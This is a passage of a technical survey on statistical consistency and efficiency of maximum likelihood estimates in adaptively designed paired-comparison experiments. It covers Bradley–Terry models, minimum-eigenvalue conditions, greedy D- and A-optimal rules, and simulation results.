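Almost all of these rules use earlier answers to choose the next pair, so it is not obvious that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to the true parameter. However, the likelihood depends on θ in the same way as it does for a fixed design. The probability of a whole record is the product, over all comparisons, of the probability that the experimenter chooses pair zₖ given the earlier answers and the probability that the rater then answers yₖ. The experimenter sees the answers but not θ, so the choice probabilities do not contain θ, even if the rule involves random draws. They only add a constant to the log-likelihood, as *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) notes for models with binary responses. The gradient and second derivatives therefore have the same formulas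 as for a fixed design, and any given record leads to the same estimate.

Choosing pairs based on earlier answers changes how the estimate varies from one experiment to another, because the list of pairs can reveal those answers. If the experimenter shows A–C after A beats B, and B–C after B beats A, anyone who sees that the second pair was A–C knows that A won the first comparison.

This can bias even a simple average. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and the experimenter compares them once, then again only if A loses. A's share of wins is 100% with probability ½, 50% with probability ¼ and 0% with probability ¼. The average share is 62.5%, although A has a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

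The individual errors are still unbiased. Let εₖ = yₖ − pₖ be the difference between an answer and its true probability. Whatever the earlier answers were, and whichever pair the experimenter chose because of them, the next error has mean zero:

E[εₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, zₖ] = 0.

Errors with this property are martingale differences, and their running sum is a martingale. They are uncorrelated but need not be independent, and versions of the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem exist for martingales. In the example, the difference between A's wins and A's expected wins averages zero. The bias appears only after dividing by the number of comparisons, which depends on the answers.

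With several parameters, we multiply by M⁻¹ instead of dividing, so the estimation error is roughly M⁻¹ Σ εₖzₖ. In an adaptive design, M depends on the same errors εₖ as the sum. The theorems below give how much information the design must collect for the estimate to be consistent despite this dependence.

### Fixed designs and the minimum eigenvalue

Let V = Σ zₖzₖᵀ be the unweighted information matrix, with smallest and largest eigenvalues λ_min and λ_max. When each item has its own score, setting one score to zero removes the direction that comparisons cannot determine.

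*Strong consistency of least squares estimates in multiple regression II* (Lai, Robbins and Wei, 1979) showed that, for linear regression with a fixed design and mild conditions on the errors, the least squares estimate is strongly consistent if λ_min goes to infinity. This condition is also necessary, and it means that Σ(bᵀzₖ)² must grow without limit for every direction b. If the sum never exceeded 10 for some b of length 1, the variance of the estimate in that direction would never fall below a tenth of the noise variance. The speed of growth does not matter. The estimate would still converge if an experimenter probed one direction only at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, which is seven times in the first million observations.

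Chen, Hu and Ying (1999), in *Strong consistency of maximum quasi-likelihood estimators in generalized linear models*, extended this result to models in which the mean answer is μ(θᵀz) for a smooth increasing function μ. Their estimator solves

Σ zₖ(yₖ − μ(θᵀzₖ)) = 0.

In the Bradley–Terry model, μ is the logistic function and this is the likelihood equation, so the estimator is the MLE. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the likelihood equation has extra weights, so the estimator differs from the MLE.

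Their Theorem 1 states that, for a fixed design, the estimator exists for all large n and is strongly consistent if λ_min goes to infinity, the design points are bounded and the errors satisfy a mild condition. Independent binary answers always meet this condition. The estimation error is of smaller order than √((log λ_min)^(1+δ) / λ_min) for any δ > 0. Earlier theorems of this type required stronger conditions. For example, one by Fahrmeir and Kaufmann from 1985 required λ_min to grow at least as fast as λ_max raised to some power greater than ½.

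The bound on the design points is an addition to the conditions for linear regression, and Chen and colleagues justify it with a counterexample. Take a logistic model with one parameter, θ\* = 1, and let the design points be zₖ = k. The sum of squares V grows like n³/3, so λ_min goes to infinity. But the comparisons become increasingly lopsided, with the better option winning the first with probability 73% and the fifth with probability 99.3%. The Fisher information, Σ k²pₖ(1 − pₖ), therefore levels off at about 1.64, and 99% of it comes from the first eight comparisons.

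Later answers therefore cannot correct a bad start. Chen and colleagues show that if the better option loses the first few comparisons and wins all the rest, the estimate stays below ½ forever. Three early losses are enough, and this sequence has a probability of about 0.15%. Smaller permanent errors are common. The better option has a 22% chance of losing only the first comparison, in which case the estimate converges to about 0.89. Bounded design points prevent these permanent errors because they keep the weights p(1 − p) away from zero for all θ near θ\*, so the Fisher information grows in proportion to V.

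### A growing minimum eigenvalue is not enough

Hu and Ljung (2008) recall in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm* that in the 1970s most control engineers believed a diverging λ_min would be enough for consistency in adaptive designs too. Ljung had proved this in 1976 for parameters that can take only finitely many values, and several people tried to extend the proof to a continuous range. Then Lai and Wei (1982) gave a counterexample in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*.

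They take a linear regression with an intercept and a slope, and an adaptive rule for the next design point:

yₙ = β₁ + β₂xₙ + εₙ

xₙ₊₁ = (average of x₁, …, xₙ) + c · (average of ε₁, …, εₙ).

The average of n errors has variance σ²/n, so the design points bunch together, and the sum of their squared deviations from the mean grows only like c²σ² log n. This sum and λ_min still go to infinity, yet the least squares slope converges to β₂ − 1/c. For example, if c = 1 and the true slope is 2, the estimate converges to 1.

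The bias is a form of regression to the mean. The rule puts x above its average whenever the errors so far have averaged more than zero. The next error has mean zero, which is below that earlier average, so high values of x come with responses that look too low. With c = σ = 1, the sum of squared deviations is about 14 after a million observations. In a fixed design with the same sum, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.27, but here the estimate is off by 1.

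No experimenter could follow this rule exactly, since it uses the errors themselves, and nobody observes those without knowing the parameters. It is a worst case. But a theorem that covers every adaptive design has to exclude it, and Lai and Wei do so by requiring that

λ_min / log λ_max → ∞.

In the counterexample, λ_max grows like n and λ_min like log n, so log λ_max/λ_min tends to a positive constant and the condition just fails. *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning* (Christopeit and Massmann, 2013) gives the accompanying assumptions about the noise. If the errors are martingale differences with bounded conditional variance, λ_min must grow faster than log λ_max raised to a power slightly above 1. If some conditional moment higher than the second is also bounded, λ_min only has to grow faster than log λ_max itself. Errors in binary answers never exceed 1 in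 absolute value, so the weaker requirement applies to comparisons.

### The theorem for adaptive comparisons

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends Lai and Wei's result to the same nonlinear models as before. When the number of parameters is fixed, the theorem requires the following assumptions.

1. Given the past, the mean of yₖ is μ(θ\*ᵀzₖ), where μ has a continuous, positive derivative.
2. The choice of zₖ depends only on what happened before answer k.
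3. The design points are bounded with probability one.
4. Some conditional moment of the errors higher than the second is bounded.
5. λ_min / log λ_max goes to infinity with probability one.

The estimator is then strongly consistent, and with probability one

‖θ̂ₙ − θ\*‖ = O(√(log λ_max / λ_min)).

For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the fourth assumption always holds. The first is that the model is correct throughout the session, so a rater's probability of preferring one option does not drift with tiredness or depend on earlier questions. The theorem does not require the parameters to lie in a known bounded set, the design to converge, or the experimenter to use the MLE when choosing pairs.

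The logistic case has a fairly short proof, which shows where the logarithm comes from. Let S = Σ εₖzₖ be the gradient at θ\*, and let m > 0 be the smallest weight p(1 − p) that any allowed z can have for θ within distance 1 of θ\*. For such a θ, write u = θ − θ\*. Along the line from θ\* through θ, the log-likelihood changes at a rate proportional to

uᵀ∇ℓ(θ) ≤ uᵀS − m uᵀVu.

Let Q = SᵀV⁻¹S, which measures the size of the gradient relative to the information collected. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, uᵀS is at most √Q · √(uᵀVu). The right-hand side above is therefore negative when m²·uᵀVu exceeds Q, which holds whenever ‖u‖ > √(Q/λ_min)/m. If this radius is less than 1, the log-likelihood falls in every outward direction just beyond it. Because the log-likelihood is concave, it has a maximum within that radius and none outside it. The estimator is consistent if Q/λ_min goes to zero.

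With a fixed design, V is not random, so the mean of Q is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) zₖᵀV⁻¹zₖ. This is at most d/4 for d parameters, however many comparisons there are. If λ_min diverges, convergence in probability follows.

In an adaptive design V depends on the answers, and that calculation fails. The way round it is to add the comparisons one at a time, using the matrix Vₖ as it stands once the experimenter has chosen pair k. If Sₖ and Qₖ are the values of S and Q after k answers, then

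Qₖ ≤ Qₖ₋₁ + 2εₖ zₖᵀVₖ⁻¹Sₖ₋₁ + εₖ² zₖᵀVₖ⁻¹zₖ.

The middle term has mean zero given the past, because everything in it except εₖ is settled before the rater answers. A martingale limit theorem shows that these terms do not change the order of the total. For the last term, Hu and Ljung use the determinant formula that also gives the D-score:

zₖᵀVₖ⁻¹zₖ = 1 − det Vₖ₋₁ / det Vₖ ≤ log det Vₖ − log det Vₖ₋₁.

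When we sum over k, all but the first and last determinants cancel, and log det V is at most d log λ_max. So Q can grow like log λ_max in an adaptive design, whereas its mean stays bounded in a fixed design. Dividing log λ_max by λ_min and taking the square root gives the rate in the theorem.

Chen and colleagues' printed proof of Theorem 2 infers A⁻² ≥ C⁻² from A ≤ C, which is valid for positive numbers but not for matrices in general. The argument above avoids this step and gives the theorem with the same condition and rate. Their printed proof of Theorem 1 is complete only if λ_max/λ_min stays bounded. Without that bound, the argument above still gives convergence in probability. It also gives strong consistency if λ_min grows faster than log λ_max, since a fixed design is a special case of an adaptive one.

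Chang (1999), in *Strong consistency of maximum quasi-likelihood estimate in generalized linear models*, independently proved strong consistency for adaptive designs under slightly stronger assumptions about the design. In the proof, Chang studies the last time a sum of martingale differences exceeds a bound.

### How sharp the condition is

Lai and Wei describe their condition as "in some sense the weakest possible". They mean that the theorem would no longer hold for all adaptive designs if "goes to infinity" were relaxed to "stays above some positive constant", because the counterexample meets the relaxed condition but gives inconsistent estimates. Some designs can fail the original condition and still give consistent estimates.

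Christopeit and Massmann (2019), in *Strong consistency of the least squares estimator in regression models*, found such a case in an economic model where people learn to forecast. The outcome depends on the latest forecast aₜ₋₁, and people then correct the forecast by a shrinking fraction of their error:

yₜ = δ + βaₜ₋₁ + εₜ

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + (γ/t)(yₜ − aₜ₋₁).

If β < 1, the forecasts converge to α = δ/(1 − β), so the design points bunch together again. When γ(1 − β) > ½, λ_min grows like log t and the ratio λ_min/log λ_max tends to a constant, as in Lai and Wei's example. The least squares slope is nevertheless strongly consistent.

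The two rules are closer than they look. When γ(1 − β) = 1, the recursion simplifies to

aₜ = α + γ · (average of ε₁, …, εₜ).

Lai and Wei's rule adds a multiple of the average error to the running average of the earlier design points, whereas this one adds the average error to a constant. Under Lai and Wei's rule, the running average drifts in response to the errors and converges to a random value. This makes the estimate inconsistent, while under this rule it is consistent, although the eigenvalues grow at the same rates in both cases. Near the boundary, therefore, the eigenvalues alone do not determine whether the estimate is consistent.

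Convergence at the boundary is also extremely slow. In Christopeit and Massmann's case, the error in the slope estimate after t observations shrinks like 1/√(log t), apart from a factor that hardly varies. Halving the error reached after a million observations would take about 10²⁴ observations in total.

The condition also has a version for weak consistency. Christopeit and Massmann (2016) point out in *Online Supplement for Estimating structural parameters in regression models with adaptive learning* that the least squares estimate converges in probability if log λ_max/λ_min goes to zero in probability.

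### Comparisons and forced coverage

If every feature difference has length at most B, then λ_max is at most B²n, and log λ_max is at most log n plus a constant. For comparisons, the condition therefore holds if λ_min grows faster than log n. *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) uses Lai and Wei's theorem for linear regression in this way. Its exploration assumptions keep λ_min above a multiple of n^(1−2t) for some t < ¼, which grows faster than log n.

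A rule that seeks out even pairs can fall short of log n. Chen and colleagues discuss an experiment with the model P(y = 1) = σ(α + βz), where the experimenter adjusts z until the two answers are equally likely. In a preference study, z could be a discount on one of two products. After each answer the experimenter changes z by the rule

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − (c/n)(yₙ − ½),

which lowers the discount if the rater took the discounted product and raises it otherwise. If c < 2/β, λ_min grows like n^(1−cβ/2), and Theorem 2 applies. With c = 1/β, for example, it grows like √n. If c is above 2/β, z approaches its target faster, at the usual rate of 1/√n. The squared distances from the target then add up to only about log n, and the theorem no longer covers the design. A more efficient search for the even point thus leaves less information about the slope β. Entropy sampling could run into the same difficulty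 if the pool always contained a nearly even pair, since even pairs carry no information about the length of θ.

An experimenter can guarantee enough growth by reserving some comparisons for coverage. The experimenter chooses d pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent, where d is the number of free parameters, and cycles through them, asking about the next pair at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and following the adaptive rule at all other steps. Each full cycle adds the same positive definite matrix to V. If the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is a, then after n comparisons λ_min is at least a times the number of completed cycles, which is about √n/d. The other comparisons cannot decrease λ_min. Since √n/log n goes to infinity, Theorem 2 applies whatever adaptive rule is used, as long as the features are bounded and the model is correct.

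The forced comparisons make up 100 of the first 10,000, or 1%, and their share keeps falling. Forcing comparisons only at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on would require fewer of them, but λ_min might then grow only in proportion to log n. That growth is enough for consistency in linear regression with a fixed design, but Theorem 2 does not guarantee consistency at that rate when the design is adaptive.

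The rate in the theorem depends strongly on how fast λ_min grows. The table gives √(log n/λ_min), leaving out the constant factor:

| Comparisons n | λ_min = √n | λ_min = n/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.096 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.012 |

At n = 10,000 the minimum eigenvalue is 100 when λ_min = √n and 1,000 in the other case, so the bounds differ by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With λ_min = √n, bringing the bound down to 0.096 would take about 2.6 million comparisons. These figures describe the worst-explored direction, and the error can be much smaller in directions that the adaptive rule samples often.

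The number of parameters also matters, although the asymptotic statement does not show it. Suppose there are 100 items and the cycle compares each of the other 99 with a common reference item, so that a = 1. The first cycle ends at step 99² = 9,801, and at n = 10,000 the forced comparisons alone guarantee only λ_min ≥ 1. For a reward model with 4,096 last-layer features, the first cycle would end after almost 17 million comparisons. In problems of this size, the forced comparisons are useful only if the experimenter makes many of them at the start or schedules them far more often. Some rules, including the adaptive Wynn algorithm that Freise and colleagues studied, need no forced steps.

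Theorem 2 does not determine how many comparisons a given budget should include, because its constant is unspecified and may differ between experiments. *Mean Square Convergence Rates for Maximum Quasi-Likelihood Estimators* comes closer to what a planner needs because it bounds the average squared error. It was written with dynamic pricing in mind, where a seller learns about demand by changing the price.

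### When the adaptive estimate is efficient

A fixed design that covers every direction also gives a consistent estimate, so consistency alone is not a reason to prefer an adaptive design. The benefit of adapting would be first-order efficiency, meaning that for large n, the estimate is as precise as if the experimenter had known θ\* from the start and used the best design for it.

The gradient at θ\* is a sum of martingale differences whose conditional covariances add up to M. If M/n converges to a fixed positive definite matrix I, and no single comparison dominates the sum, then by the martingale central limit theorem √n(θ̂ₙ − θ\*) is asymptotically normal with covariance I⁻¹, just as with independent data. The second condition holds when the features are bounded. The estimate is efficient for a chosen criterion if I is also the average information of the locally optimal design at θ\*.

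Probal Chaudhuri and Per Mykland's *Nonlinear experiments* (1993) studies a two-stage design that aims at this. The experimenter uses a static design to get a first estimate, then follows the greedy rule with the D-criterion. Under regularity conditions, the design converges to the D-optimal one for the true parameter. Their *On efficient designing of nonlinear experiments* (1995) derives conditions on adaptive designs under which the MLE is first-order efficient, for models that depend smoothly enough on their parameters. These results cover the D-criterion and other criteria based on Fisher information.

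For comparisons, if the estimate converges to θ\*, the weights calculated from it converge to the true weights. The design chosen using those weights then approaches the optimal design, and M/n approaches the optimal information matrix. The static stage must be large enough to start this convergence, but its share of the budget should go to zero as n grows. If 500 of 10,000 comparisons go to a static stage and contribute nothing useful, the variance of the estimate is about 5% higher than with the optimal design throughout. By the same calculation, forced coverage at the square-numbered steps raises the variance by at most 1%, and this loss vanishes as n grows. Permanently reserving one comparison in ten for coverage can raise the variance by up to 11%, however long the study runs.

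Later work has established asymptotic normality for other ways of choosing design points. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* lets the experimenter choose p points at a time from one estimate, which suits raters who work in parallel. Its conditions include strong consistency of the estimates that guide the choice. *Asymptotic properties of adaptive designs through differentiability in quadratic mean* (2023) proves normality under a smoothness assumption that concerns the model's probabilities on average instead of the derivatives at every point. Its examples include the Bruceton test, which raises or lowers a stimulus by a fixed step after each binary response. That rule is not designed to maximise information, so the normal approximation can hold for an adaptive design that is far from efficient.

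## Theorems and simulations on the greedy information rule

If the raters follow the model and the parameters are bounded, the greedy information rule does not get stuck on a bad early estimate, though this is hard to prove with several parameters. Getting stuck would mean repeatedly picking pairs whose answers never reveal the error. This is a concern because the rule makes no comparisons purely for coverage, and some related rules in control theory do get stuck in this way.

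### Rules that get stuck

Engineers and sellers often have to act while still estimating the effects of their actions. A simple approach, called certainty-equivalence control, is to fit a model and then take the action that would be best if the model were true.

Suppose an action x earns 2x − x² on average, so the best action is x = 1, which earns 1. The experimenter knows that the curve has the form θ₁x + θ₂x² and currently estimates it as 3x − 3x². The estimated curve peaks at x = 0.5, where both it and the true curve equal 0.75. The experimenter therefore keeps choosing 0.5, the results keep matching the prediction, and the experimenter gets no evidence that x = 1 is better.

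Pronzato's *Adaptive optimization and D-optimum experimental design* (2000) cites an analysis of this kind of curve, which found that the actions can converge to values other than the best one. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1982 that certainty-equivalence control can settle on a wrong action even when the response is a straight line. N. Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi later called this problem "incomplete learning", in which the estimates have a positive probability of converging to a wrong value where further observations are uninformative.

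Adding some random actions can solve the problem. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) studies certainty equivalence with occasional random exploration in linear systems with quadratic costs. It shows that the total extra cost over T steps, compared with the best policy, grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

Another remedy is to add a bonus for informative actions. In the scheme that Pronzato analyses, the next action maximises

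η(θ̂ₖ, x) + αₖ · f(x)ᵀMₖ⁻¹f(x),

where η is the estimated earnings, f(x) is the vector of regressors and Mₖ is the sum of f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ so far. The bonus is the same variance term that appears in the D-criterion. Control engineers usually kept its weight αₖ constant. Pronzato shows that a constant weight does not guarantee enough information for the consistency theorem of Lai and Wei, because the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. It is sufficient for αₖ to grow slightly faster than log k but more slowly than k. The estimates are then strongly consistent and the average earnings converge to the maximum.

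Pronzato also simulated 1,000 steps with each of three weights. The best action was 0.1, in a range from −1 to 1.

| Weight αₖ | Value at step 200 | Value at step 1,000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | The actions did not converge to the best one |
| 0.05(log k)² | 1.4 | 2.4 | The actions converged to the best one |
| 0.007k | 1.4 | 7.0 | The actions kept moving across the whole range |

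The weight has to keep growing. The constant weight failed even though it was the largest of the three for the first 200 steps, so a lack of early exploration did not cause the failure.

Dropping the earnings term and keeping only the bonus gives the greedy information rule with the D-criterion. This removes the conflict between earning and learning. But for comparisons, the bonus also contains the weight p(1 − p), which the experimenter has to calculate from an estimate that may be wrong.

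### What 50:50 pairs leave unknown

Entropy sampling, which picks the pair predicted to be closest to 50:50, also acts on the current estimate, and it has a blind spot that we can calculate. Let v = θ̂/‖θ̂‖ be the direction of the current estimate. The information that one comparison gives along this direction is

vᵀ[p(1 − p)zzᵀ]v = p(1 − p) · (zᵀθ̂)² / ‖θ̂‖².

If the model predicts exactly 50:50, then zᵀθ̂ = 0 and the comparison gives no information along θ̂, even if the prediction is wrong. Near-even pairs are only slightly better. If ‖θ̂‖ = 2 and the predicted probability is 55%, the predicted gap zᵀθ̂ is 0.20 and the comparison contributes at most 0.0025 along θ̂. A pair with a predicted gap of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, contributes about 0.105 if the prediction is right, as much as about 42 of the near-even comparisons.

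For a given θ̂, the contribution is proportional to g²σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), where g is the gap. This is largest at g = 2.4, when the better option wins about 92% of the time. Fairly lopsided pairs are therefore best for learning how decisive the raters are, if the pool contains any.

In practice θ̂ keeps changing, so pairs that looked evenly matched under earlier estimates give a little information along the latest one. If the true gap in the kth comparison shrinks like 1/√k, the squared gaps over n comparisons add up to only about log n. With ‖θ‖ = 1 and feature differences of length 1, a million comparisons would give information of about 3.6 along θ, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.5. In a perpendicular direction that all the comparisons cover, the standard error would be 0.002.

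A developer who needs only a ranking can tolerate a poor estimate of θ's length, because multiplying θ by a positive constant changes the predicted probabilities but not the order of the options. But with separate items, the same rule may not compare groups of items estimated to be far apart, which leaves the distance between the groups uncertain.

### One unknown parameter

When only one number is unknown, asking 50:50 questions can be the right strategy. Chang and Ying (2009) proved this in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* for computerized adaptive tests, which choose each question according to the examinee's earlier answers. In the Rasch model, an examinee of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). The difficulties are known from earlier data, so only θ is unknown. The same model describes comparisons of one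 new response with reference responses whose scores are known.

The most informative question has b = θ, so the procedure is as follows.

1. Ask harder and harder questions until the examinee makes a mistake. If the first answer is wrong, ask easier and easier questions until one is right.
2. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate. It is finite because the record contains both a right and a wrong answer.
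3. Ask a question whose difficulty equals the estimate, and return to step 2.

If questions of every difficulty are available, the estimate is strongly consistent and asymptotically normal with variance 4/n. An experimenter who knew θ from the start and asked only questions with b = θ would get the same variance. With a limited question bank, consistency and normality still hold, but the variance is larger.

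This does not contradict the calculation for vectors. The known difficulty b is a fixed reference point, so a question with 50:50 odds still shows where θ lies relative to b. In the linear preference model without known scores, a pair with 50:50 odds shows only that θ is perpendicular to z.

Even with one parameter to estimate, maximising information can go wrong. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is p = σ(a(θ − b)), where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker examinees. The question's information about θ is a²p(1 − p). At b = θ this equals a²/4, so the rule favours the sharpest question available. But if b differs from θ at all, the information goes to zero as a grows, so a very sharp question can be almost useless even when b is close to θ.

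Chang and Ying construct an example in which a = k³ for question k. As in Chen and colleagues' example with growing design points, later answers cannot correct a bad start. With positive probability, the examinee gives enough wrong answers at first and only right ones afterwards that the estimate stays more than 1 below the true ability forever. At the other extreme, if a = 1/k, the total information never exceeds about 0.41, so no number of questions is enough to estimate the ability precisely.

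If a stays between two fixed positive bounds, both problems disappear and the estimator is strongly consistent whichever values of a the experimenter chooses. For comparisons, a corresponds to the length of the feature difference. Chang and Ying's simulations also support using blunt questions first and sharp ones later. By analogy, a design for comparisons could leave pairs with very large feature differences until the estimate is good enough to place them well.

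### Several parameters under the D-criterion

With several parameters, the rule must cover every direction in parameter space as well as find the right level. Pronzato proved the first general result in 2010, in *One-step ahead adaptive D-optimal design on a finite design space*. When the set of possible design points is finite, the greedy D-optimal rule gives strongly consistent least squares estimates in nonlinear regression, and the information matrix converges to the D-optimal one for the true parameter. A similar result holds for maximum likelihood with yes-or-no responses.

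*A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* identifies the crucial assumption for this result besides finiteness, which is that the mean responses at any d different design points determine the d parameters θ. This assumption suits the D-criterion because the rule never repeats a pair that already has more than a share 1/d of the comparisons, so in the long run at least d pairs must keep a substantial share. Under the assumption, those pairs always provide enough information to determine θ.

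This assumption usually fails for comparisons of separate items. It holds for three items, which have two free parameters, because any two of the three pairs link all the items. But four items have three free parameters, and the three pairs A–B, B–C and A–C leave D's score unknown.

Freise and colleagues removed both restrictions for generalized linear models, which include the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores. Their design points can come from any compact region, such as all feature differences up to a given length. The main step in their proof is to show that the greedy D-optimal rule cannot neglect a direction.

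The limit on repeats also applies to clusters of pairs. If a group of nearly identical pairs already makes up clearly more than 1/d of the comparisons, the next pair comes from outside the group. This matters in a continuous region, where the rule could otherwise choose a slightly different version of the same pair each time. A second result concerns designs that are nearly flat. If a share s of the comparisons lies in a subspace that misses some direction, n times the largest D-score is at least 1/(1 − s), which is 100 at s = 0.99. For comparison, the average of n times the D-score over all the comparisons already made is always d.

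These results imply that the smallest eigenvalue of the average information matrix stays above a positive constant. The total information in the least explored direction therefore grows in proportion to n, much faster than the minimum eigenvalue condition requires. As a result, the estimates are strongly consistent and the design becomes D-optimal for the true parameter. The estimates are also asymptotically normal if the true parameter is not on the boundary of the allowed set.

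This part of the proof holds for any sequence of parameter values the experimenter plugs into the rule, even if every value is wrong. It therefore does not need to assume good estimates to show that the rule explores well, which would be circular because good estimates depend on good exploration. In certainty-equivalence control, by contrast, a wrong estimate can remove the reason to explore.

The result requires the parameters to lie in a known bounded set, an assumption that Freise and colleagues call "somewhat disturbing but, presently, indispensable". If the set allows score gaps of up to 6, the smallest possible weight p(1 − p) is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the largest. The guaranteed amount of exploration can then be very small, even though it grows in proportion to n.

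*Convergence of least squares estimators in the adaptive Wynn algorithm* (2019), by the same authors, covers nonlinear models that satisfy Pronzato's assumption. For each batch, its *p-step-ahead* algorithm chooses the d design points that would form the best equal-weight design at the current estimate. The estimates are also consistent, but the algorithm reaches the D-optimal design only if d points are enough for an optimal design. In the earlier example with item scores of 0, 0 and 2, the optimal design uses all three pairs although there are only two parameters. A design limited to the best two pairs would be about 5% less efficient.

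### GI0 and GI1

Li and Zhao extend the theory from the D-criterion to a broad family of criteria, for a finite set of possible comparisons. They describe the case of several parameters as an open problem, although Freise and colleagues had already solved it for the D-criterion in generalized linear models. Their results cover two versions of the greedy information rule. The zero-order rule, GI0, computes the criterion exactly for each candidate and picks the pair that minimises

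G[(M + w zzᵀ)⁻¹],

where G is a function of the approximate covariance matrix, such as its log-determinant or its trace. The first-order rule, GI1, is the faster approximation described earlier. For the usual family of criteria, which has a parameter q ≥ 0, GI1 picks the pair with the largest

w · zᵀM^(−q−1)z.

Setting q = 0 gives the D-score, and setting q = 1 gives a score for the A-criterion. The E-criterion is the limit as q goes to infinity and is not in the family.

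The inverse matrix in this formula steers the rule towards neglected directions. Suppose two candidate pairs have perpendicular feature differences of length 1. The first pair is evenly matched, with w = 0.25, and raters have compared it 100 times. The second has a predicted gap of 2, with w = 0.105, and raters have compared it twice. M is then diagonal with entries 25 and 0.21.

| Rule | Even pair, asked 100 times | Lopsided pair, asked twice | Choice |
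|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to 50:50 | 50% | 88% | Even pair |
| GI1, D-criterion | 0.01 | 0.5 | Lopsided pair |
| GI1, A-criterion | 0.0004 | 2.4 | Lopsided pair |

In the long run, the D-criterion divides the comparisons equally between the two pairs. The A-criterion gives 61% to the lopsided pair, because each answer about that pair is less informative, so it takes more answers to reduce the pair's variance.

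Li and Zhao's general proof follows the same idea. They split M into the contributions of the frequently chosen pairs and of the rest. If the frequent pairs leave a direction uncovered, M⁻¹ is very large in that direction, so a neglected pair that covers it gets a very high score, while the score of the most frequent pair stays bounded. The rule therefore stops choosing the most frequent pair until the neglected ones have caught up, so some set of pairs sufficient to determine θ receives at least a fixed fraction of the comparisons.

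A rule that looks one step ahead can find the best long-run shares partly because the criterion is a convex function of the shares. Suppose first that the experimenter knows θ\*. By convexity, moving a fraction 1/n of the weight towards the optimal shares would reduce the excess over the optimum by at least a fraction 1/n. The experimenter can add only one pair at each step, but to first order the change is linear in the mixture, so some single pair does at least as well as the optimal mixture. The approximation error is of order 1/n² at each step, so the excess falls at least as fast as log n/n. Li and Zhao then use a martingale argument to deal with the errors in θ̂.

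Under regularity conditions, both rules give strongly consistent estimates. If the optimal shares are unique, the actual shares converge to them with probability one, and the estimate is asymptotically normal with the covariance matrix of the optimal design. If several sets of shares are optimal, the actual shares may not converge, but the criterion still converges to its optimal value. The experimenter can compute standard errors from the accumulated information at the final estimate, as if the comparisons had been fixed in advance.

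The rules are also asymptotically optimal when the criterion matches the loss the experimenter cares about. With the A-criterion, n times the mean squared error converges to the lowest value that any unbiased estimator can achieve under any adaptive design. This bound covers only unbiased estimators, so a biased one might do better, and the MLE is itself biased in finite samples. Li and Zhao therefore add a second bound, on the worst-case risk of estimators over parameters close to the true one, and the MLE with GI0 or GI1 attains it too.

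### The Bradley–Terry case and early stopping

For Bradley–Terry comparisons of separate items, Li and Zhao reduce the conditions to a short list.

1. One score is fixed at zero.
2. The pairs that raters may compare link all the items, directly or through others.
3. The starting comparisons also link all the items.
4. The scores lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, with the true scores in its interior.
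5. The criterion belongs to the family with q ≥ 0.

The experimenter need not make every pair available, and the starting set can have as few comparisons as one less than the number of items. The bounded set is the hardest condition to check. Li and Zhao suggest a large box, such as all scores between −r and r. With r = 3, the box excludes any item that beats the reference item more than about 95% of the time.

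Their theory also covers experiments that stop when the estimate is precise enough instead of after a fixed number of comparisons. The threshold c can be set on the estimated mean squared error of all the scores, as in the stopping rule described earlier, or on the estimated standard error of a chosen quantity, such as the gap between two items' scores. As c goes to zero, the estimate at the stopping time is consistent and the usual confidence intervals remain valid.

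Both rules stop based on estimated precision. The normality theorem does not cover an experimenter who stops as soon as one option appears significantly better. Such an experimenter checks the same gap repeatedly and stops when random errors have made it look large.

### Simulations of GI0 and GI1

To test how well the asymptotic theory holds at realistic sample sizes, Li and Zhao simulated a problem with two parameters and three possible yes-or-no experiments. The probabilities of a "yes" were σ(θ₁ − 0.1), σ(θ₂) and σ(θ₁/2 + θ₂). The true parameters were 1 and 0, and the first nine observations used each experiment three times. They used the A-criterion and repeated the simulation 20,000 times.

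The simulations compared GI0 and GI1 with uniform random selection and with two oracle methods, which were given the optimal shares. One oracle drew experiments at random in those proportions. The other always chose the experiment furthest below its optimal share. GI0 and GI1 had nearly the same mean squared error as the second oracle, and all three did better than uniform selection and the random oracle. The random oracle did worse because its actual shares fluctuated around the optimal ones.

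The possible gain in this example was modest. From the information matrices, the optimal shares are about 51%, 38% and 11%, and uniform selection has a long-run mean squared error about 12% above the minimum. The simulation shows that the greedy rule can match an oracle, but it does not test how much adaptive design can help in a harder problem.

Li and Zhao also used 1,000 replications to check how often a nominal 95% confidence interval for one combination of the two parameters contained the true value.

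| Stopping point | GI0 | GI1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 observations | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| 50 observations | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 100 observations | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| Estimated standard error of 0.1 | 95.5% | 93.8% |

The simulation error is up to about 0.8 percentage points, so coverage differs clearly from 95% only at 25 observations, where the intervals are too wide. The experiments in the last row are much longer than the others. A standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 770 observations here, according to the asymptotic formula.

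Performance is less predictable when the number of parameters is close to the number of comparisons. In another simulation, 51 items had Bradley–Terry scores, and raters could compare each item with only four others. After 150 comparisons, the design criterion was still far from its optimal value and the estimates had substantial errors, but GI0 and GI1 had much smaller errors than uniform selection. Li and Zhao note that their consistency results do not hold when there are at least as many parameters as comparisons.

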